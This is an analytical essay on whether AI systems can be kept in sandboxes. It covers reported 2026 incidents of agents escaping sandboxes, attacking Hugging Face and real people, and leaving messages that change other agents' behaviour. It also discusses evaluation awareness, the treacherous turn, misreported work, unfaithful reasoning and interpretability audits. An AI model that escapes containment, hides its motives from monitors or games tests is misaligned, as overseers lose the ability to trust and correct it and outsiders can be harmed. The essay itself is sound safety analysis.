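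OpenAI also tried to measure the boxed AI's ability directly by having its strongest models attack the new defences. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. Such testing is probably the best available way to estimate what an AI of the same strength could do, and it found holes that OpenAI could then close. But a model testing a box built for models like itself might hide a hole it finds, so the developers can rely on its reports only if they trust its motives.

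The blogger Alderson, who works on software security, thinks the laboratories brought the wrong habits to the problem. AI researchers are used to methods that work most of the time, but a security engineer doesn't consider a known hole fixed if the fix works 99.99% of the time. He also points to a failure that no containment barrier would have prevented. On 27 June, well before the attack on Hugging Face, an alarm went off at OpenAI, and the responders correctly traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the run. Similarly, Anthropic has admitted that its reviewers sometimes dismissed real warnings as false alarms.

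Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that many AI safety researchers see these incidents as a crisis of alignment, while security practitioners mostly see companies that neglected basic precautions. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* want tighter oversight and no panic. Kapoor and Narayanan side mainly with the security practitioners. They think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that extra money is more likely to help if spent on control than on alignment. But they don't think thirty-year-old security methods are enough, and they expect control to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it.

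Sandboxes are sometimes insecure in ways that are hard to anticipate. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), from Anthropic, therefore shifts the question from whether a model can escape to whether it will. O'Rahilly and Kaviani gave Claude routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful left outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to behave badly far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. A developer can use such measures without a deep theory of what drives the model, as long as the model tends to respect a rule once it knows about it.

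In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments, but one of his observations complicates both sides of the debate. OpenAI's agents left instructions for one another across their sandboxes, and these changed the behavior of the agents that read them. Green calls this "the two halves of a worm", a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. One half is a message that takes over an agent, and the other is an agent that will pass the message on. He adds that personal AI agents connected by email or shared documents would have both halves too.

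A developer who had established every agent's motives before the test would therefore have had to do it again after the first message arrived. Knowledge of an AI's motives stays accurate only until something changes them, and isolating AIs from one another is one way to help prevent that. The argument says a safe box depends on understanding motives, but in this case developers also need containment to keep that understanding accurate.

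### Could a better box make things worse?

If the engineers do well, boxes may hold for years before one fails. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that a late failure might be worse than an early one.

Cappelen and colleagues imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk for a better grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so the kind thing is to refuse it and let her break an ankle now. The argument about AI has the same structure. A safety failure will happen at some point, and the more powerful AI is when it first happens, the worse things will be. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. So, if people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, they shouldn't adopt the measures. Cappelen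 and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since the steps look sound but hardly anyone will accept the conclusion, and they challenge defenders of AI safety to choose which step to reject.

An example with invented numbers shows when the argument would work against boxes. Suppose that an unboxed AI has a 50% chance each year of causing a disaster and that a box reduces this to 10%. The damage from a disaster is 1 unit in the first year and doubles every year as AI gets more powerful. Like the argument, the table counts only the first disaster.

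| Years until the danger ends | Expected damage without a box | Expected damage with a box |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 44.5 |

Over ten years, the box still lowers the chance of a disaster from nearly 100% to 65%. But the disasters it postpones are so much bigger that the expected damage is about nine times as high as without it. Over three years, the box is clearly worth having. Bostrom's view of capability control as a temporary measure still holds if "temporary" means something like three years and people use the time to build AIs that no longer need a box.

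Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply and think all of them face serious difficulties. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people, as the ignored alarm of 27 June illustrates. They add that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while doing damage requires no precision. If developers also use AI to improve safety, safety and danger may stay roughly level, but then a single bad period is enough to cause failure, and the later it comes, the worse it will be.

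Another reply is to limit the damage a failing AI can do, as a net under a climber limits the harm from a fall. The comparison between a box and chalk is less apt here, because a box also works partly like a rope. If an AI gets through one layer and finds no passwords and no network connection, it can do much less damage than its abilities would suggest.

The remaining replies concern what happens after the first disaster. People who survived an early one would presumably go on building AI, so the table makes the unboxed world look safer than it is by leaving out later disasters. The survivors might also learn from the first one. The events of 2026 are encouraging in this respect, because Kapoor and Narayanan note that the rogue agents attracted wide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. The attack on Hugging Face was nowhere near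 a failure as Cappelen and colleagues define it, which is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. A box with a good alarm can provide more lessons of this kind, because its builders learn from failed escape attempts.

How much safety a box adds depends largely on what its owners do once they have it. Turchin worries that a complex containment system may encourage them to run more dangerous experiments, much as a helmet may encourage a motorcyclist to ride faster. Anthropic's experience shows some sign of this. A year before it published its account of containment, the company would have "rejected out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May 2026 such access was routine and made its developers more productive. The company reports that safeguards and training have made failures steadily less likely, but that the damage a failure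 could do has grown with the models' abilities.

Owners could break this connection by refusing to treat a better box as sufficient reason to put a stronger AI in it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes some way towards this by calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, including investigations of misalignment incidents as well as technical safeguards. OpenAI says it is still building towards full safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

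## Can anyone learn an AI's motives before trusting it outside the box?

Developers who write a safety case for a new model need evidence about its motives, and they get most of it by giving the model tasks and watching what it does. While the model's motives are unknown, they can do this safely only in a box. But according to the argument about leaky boxes, nobody can give assurance that the box is secure without understanding the motives of the AI inside. The developers therefore seem to need the results of their tests before they can start testing.

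Developers can avoid this circularity at first by starting with weak AIs, because ordinary security testing can show that a box will hold a weak AI whatever its motives.

Examiners can also learn a little about an AI's motives without giving it much to do. They can search its training data for anything likely to teach it bad habits, or study its internal activity while it reads harmless text and has no tools. But an idle AI provides little evidence of its motives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a motive because they had tasks they couldn't finish, and an examiner who never set them such a task would probably have found nothing wrong.

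### Extending trust step by step

Developers could start by confining a weak AI that they are sure they can hold. They would study it and give it a little more access if they liked what they found. Then they would build a model that is only slightly more capable, so they would expect the box to hold it too. They would also expect its motives to resemble its predecessor's, because they trained it in much the same way.

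Even a small chance that motives change from one model to the next adds up over many models. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of acquiring a motive to escape that the previous one lacked. Over ten models, the chance that this happens at least once is 40%. If tests catch four out of five such changes and the developers fix whatever the tests catch, the chance of missing at least one falls to about 10%. If tests catch only two in five, it is 26%. So the method works only if the tests stay effective as models improve, and a more capable model may be better at passing tests it ought to fail.

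Anthropic already reasons partly in this way. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) claims, as one of its main points, that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. The company bases this on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, on the particular training these models received, and on direct tests of their behaviour. It lists as one limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would undermine the step-by-step method, because the last model would then be a poor guide to the next.

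Trust can also go down. In its *System Card* (2026) for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain. The change counts in favour of the method, but Anthropic still released the models. The method protects people only if developers are prepared to stop when a result is bad enough.

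### Raising AIs in a simulated world

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) recommends keeping early AIs in virtual worlds, where developers could learn their motives by watching how they behave in many different environments. The developers would leave any AI with undesirable properties in isolation and give the others more access in stages, starting with limited communication. Later, they would connect these AIs to bodies or machinery in our world and let them see their own code.

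Chalmers suggests giving the virtual world a simple physics and running the AIs' minds as separate processes, much as video games do. An AI that examined its virtual body would find no brain, so Chalmers expects such AIs to become Cartesian dualists, who believe that the mind is separate from the body. Separating their minds from the virtual world would make the AIs safer, because an AI that can't find the processes behind its own thinking will have trouble improving them. He also suggests giving early AIs a strong aversion to creating more AIs, so that people have time to study each generation before the next one appears.

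He doubts that developers could simply switch off a simulated world whose inhabitants disappointed them. If the AIs were conscious, he writes, this would be "a form of genocide". The developers could instead slow the simulation down and build a different one.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI modelled on the brain, later developed a similar plan using "simboxes", simulated worlds whose AI inhabitants have old-fashioned technology and know nothing about computers, so they have no reason to suspect that they are in a simulation. Developers would compare different designs by how well the AIs treated one another, then build the next generation from the most altruistic. The attraction is that an AI that doesn't know anyone is watching has no reason to fake good behaviour.

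Even if the deception worked, the developers would learn only how the AI treats its neighbours in that world. An AI that is kind to simulated villagers has never met anyone who could switch it off or retrain it, and its developers worry most about how it would treat those people. Releasing it would also mean telling it that its whole life had been an experiment, which might change its attitude to the developers. A virtual world is better for finding bad motives than for confirming good ones, since cruelty to the villagers would be a good reason not to release an AI.

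Neither plan suits today's language models, which are trained on text about computers, simulations and AI safety tests. Developers also train them in huge numbers of artificial environments, so the models have good reason to suspect that any situation is artificial. In addition to Chalmers's worry that an AI would discover that its world was simulated, developers now have to worry that it will mistake the real world for a simulation.

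### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's treacherous turn is the main reason to doubt that a clean test record can establish an AI's motives. Danaher describes how it would work in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. An AI with unfriendly goals realises that people will let it out if it seems friendly, so it behaves well in the box. It acts on its goals only once it is so strong that "human opposition is ineffectual". Until then, it may hide new abilities by deliberately failing some of the harder tests. If its programmers examine its internal workings, it may disguise those too.

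This would make the step-by-step method fail after the AI has already gained more access. A weak AI would behave well because it is weak, and its developers would mistake this for good character. They would keep giving it more access until good behaviour no longer benefited it. Bostrom sees one possible chance to catch the deception, in the brief period after the AI first thinks of deceiving people and before it has hidden the thought.

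Danaher objects that this reasoning proves too much, and compares it to sceptical theism. Many people argue that a perfectly good God probably doesn't exist, because some suffering appears to serve no purpose. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to judge, since God may have reasons beyond our understanding. On Danaher's reading, Bostrom similarly denies that we can infer that an AI is good from its appearing good, because it can plan further ahead than we can follow.

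Anyone who finds an injured child tied to a tree should obviously help, but a sceptical theist seems unable to rule out that the suffering serves some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn creates a similar problem, though only for beliefs about AI. If a dangerous AI can hide its intelligence, then for all anyone knows one already exists. He suggests, not very seriously, that Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might be hiding its intelligence until it can act.

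Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this and doesn't choose between them. The first is that Bostrom's idea is absurd and he should give it up or revise it, because it would require people to distrust inferences about technology that have served them well. Danaher likens the idea to the philosopher David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which everybody ignores even though nobody can refute it. The second is that Bostrom is right but hasn't gone far enough, and people should shut down AI research at once and hope it isn't already too late. Danaher thinks the participants need to agree on how plausible a scenario must be before it counts.

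The comparison with Hume seems to me the weak part.

The AI in Bostrom's story has a reason to behave well only while people are testing it, so its good behaviour may not continue once it is free. This doubt doesn't apply to the sunrise, which doesn't depend on whether astronomers are watching. A restaurant that is always clean for scheduled inspections raises a similar doubt, even for someone who generally trusts restaurants. The usual remedy is to inspect without warning.

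The value of good behaviour as evidence depends on how well the AI can recognise a test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI is treacherous, that a treacherous AI would misbehave in one in 20 of the tests it mistook for real work, and that a benign AI would never misbehave. The table gives the chance that the AI is treacherous after it has passed every test.

| Share of tests a treacherous AI recognises | After 100 clean tests | After 1,000 clean tests |
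|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 6.3% | 0.07% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If an AI recognises nine tests in ten, each clean result provides about a tenth as much evidence, so developers need ten times as many. Danaher's worry is fully justified only in the bottom row, where no number of tests helps. An AI might reach that row by behaving well whenever it suspects, even slightly, that it is being tested. But if it is equally suspicious during real work, it will have to behave well there too, and people will get what they wanted for as long as it remains suspicious.

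A treacherous turn also requires several abilities together. The AI has to understand that people are judging it, keep pretending, and judge correctly when it can stop. Models that acquire these abilities gradually will probably make clumsy attempts at deception first, as the agents that altered their own transcripts in July 2026 did, though developers know only about the attempts they catch.

### Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test

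Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, has become much more common. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. When the UK government's AI Security Institute recently tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

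The 96% figure counts runs in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, not tests it correctly recognised. A model that raised it just as often in real work would not be distinguishing between the two. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) cast models as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It also examined separately whether the models tended to distinguish tests from real use and whether they were able to.

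*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic uses. An investigator reviews each transcript of an automated audit with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge gives the transcript a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

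Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic acknowledges that the model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changes what the model does, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because suspicion distorts test results only if it changes the model's behaviour.

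A small experiment suggests that Claude Fable 5.2 behaves differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave the model a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. (Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) When peralice added a line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

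The experiment covered a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, a gap of 27 percentage points is large, and the unlabelled 34% is also informative. If Fable 5.2 had already been certain it was being tested, the extra line should have made little difference. Elsewhere in peralice's benchmark, the model had cheated so rarely that peralice briefly thought Anthropic might have solved the problem, until a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed some of its solutions.

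Researchers can get at least a rough idea of how much a normal test understates the problem by changing a model's awareness of being evaluated and comparing the results. Hobbhahn reported that removing this awareness led models to do more covert harm, while adding it led them to do less. Apollo Research (2026), where Hobbhahn works, has since warned that the difficulty will grow because more capable models should be better at concealing their awareness.

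The same uncertainty applies when a model behaves well. During a hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI and Anthropic both investigated and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tried. But they disagree over why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have had better training, or they may have been better at noticing the evaluation. A developer needs to know which explanation is right before deciding whether to trust one of these models outside its box.

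### What a model writes about its reasons

Chains of thought have been the best evidence of motive so far. They led Cotra to correct her first guess about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, which she could hardly have done from the agents' actions alone. But a chain of thought can leave out what influenced the model.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Those models are old now, and a hint is a minor influence compared with a motive to escape, but the result shows that a plausible chain of thought can omit what decided the answer.

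AISI's investigation of the July incident found a different problem, in which the model gave a reason that didn't hold up. The institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left the model's internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

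Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often used invalid justifications to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. To check whether this was an honest mistake, the researchers also asked the model directly about the situation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people.

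So the belief that nobody was real can't fully explain the attacks. It looks more like an excuse, although the researchers' evidence doesn't establish the model's actual motive. The finding also weakens the innocent explanation of the six break-ins in Anthropic's records, but doesn't refute it, because Anthropic had misinformed Claude in those cases.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This advice is also sensible because, if calling a situation simulated were enough to excuse a model, training might well produce models that say it.

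Written reasoning may also become less informative because models need it less. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. Models have also become better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over a very long text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

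Stated reasons are still useful if researchers treat them as hypotheses to test. If an agent writes that it resisted shutdown to protect its task, researchers can remove the threat to the task and see whether the agent still resists. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in their study of self-preservation, and their results mostly supported the stated reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues tested the reason Mythos 5 gave, and their results did not support it.

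### What goes on inside the network

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to work out what it is computing. In principle, this could reveal a motive that a model neither acts on during tests nor mentions in its reasoning. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because researchers need to understand only the particular network they are studying.

A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether investigators could find a goal that had been deliberately hidden in a language model. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about the flaws of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One document said that reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, even when it didn't belong in them. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws.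 It also exploited flaws they had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggested that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to admit to having this goal.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its internals and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find it. One technique the successful teams used was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many simpler patterns that people can try to label. Patterns related to flaws in reward models gave the investigators a lead they could follow into the training documents.

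The experiment is encouraging, but it was easier than the real task in important ways. The teams had good reason to think there was something to find, and the training data contained documents that practically described the goal. If a motive emerged from ordinary training, there might be no such documents. The motive might also be a collection of habits rather than a single goal, and those habits might lead the AI to escape only in certain situations.

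Researchers have found partial evidence about what motivates current models. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these were transgressions as it carried them out. That rules out simple ignorance of the rules. The company also found that the model did not always disclose that it knew it was being tested. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a research review, likewise describes a Mythos model that behaved as if it knew about a test but showed no sign of this in its chain of thought.

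Developers can use these readings to learn what a model noticed, but that is less than knowing what it wants. A model that knows an action breaks a rule could still take it for many different reasons. The readings also need interpreting. In the audits that produced the 43% figure, a judge decided whether the internal signs of awareness had shaped a choice, so an error by the judge would appear to be a fact about the model.

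### How much do developers need to know?

Nobody can yet give a full account of a frontier model's goals. If containment required one, no laboratory could rely on a box to hold a highly capable AI. But to prevent escape, developers may need only good evidence that the AI isn't looking for a way out.

Finding out whether an AI is looking for an exit requires less than finding out why. It also covers motives that nobody has thought of, because an AI would have to look for an exit whether it wanted more computing power, objected to its work or was playing a captive in a story. In the July attack, developers could have seen the search in the agents' own words without any theory of what motivated it.

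The evidence is most convincing when an escape would take a lot of planning. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. As models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning, fewer escapes will need reasoning that a monitor can read, and developers will have to rely more on the models' internal activity.

Evidence that a model isn't searching for a way out today also doesn't show that it won't start tomorrow, so developers have to know enough to say when it might. For the July agents, knowing that they kept looking for other ways to pass when a task was impossible would have been enough. That is far from a full account of their motives, but it is still knowledge of motive, and developers can gain it by varying the tasks they give a model in a box they know can hold it.

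Anthropic's *Risk Report* also makes its case without trying to list everything the company's models want. It argues that strong hidden abilities are unlikely, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if the company were wrong. Each claim makes the others less critical, but they share some weaknesses. The company itself acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. A model that recognised its tests could hide both its abilities and its motives, so the first two claims might fail together.
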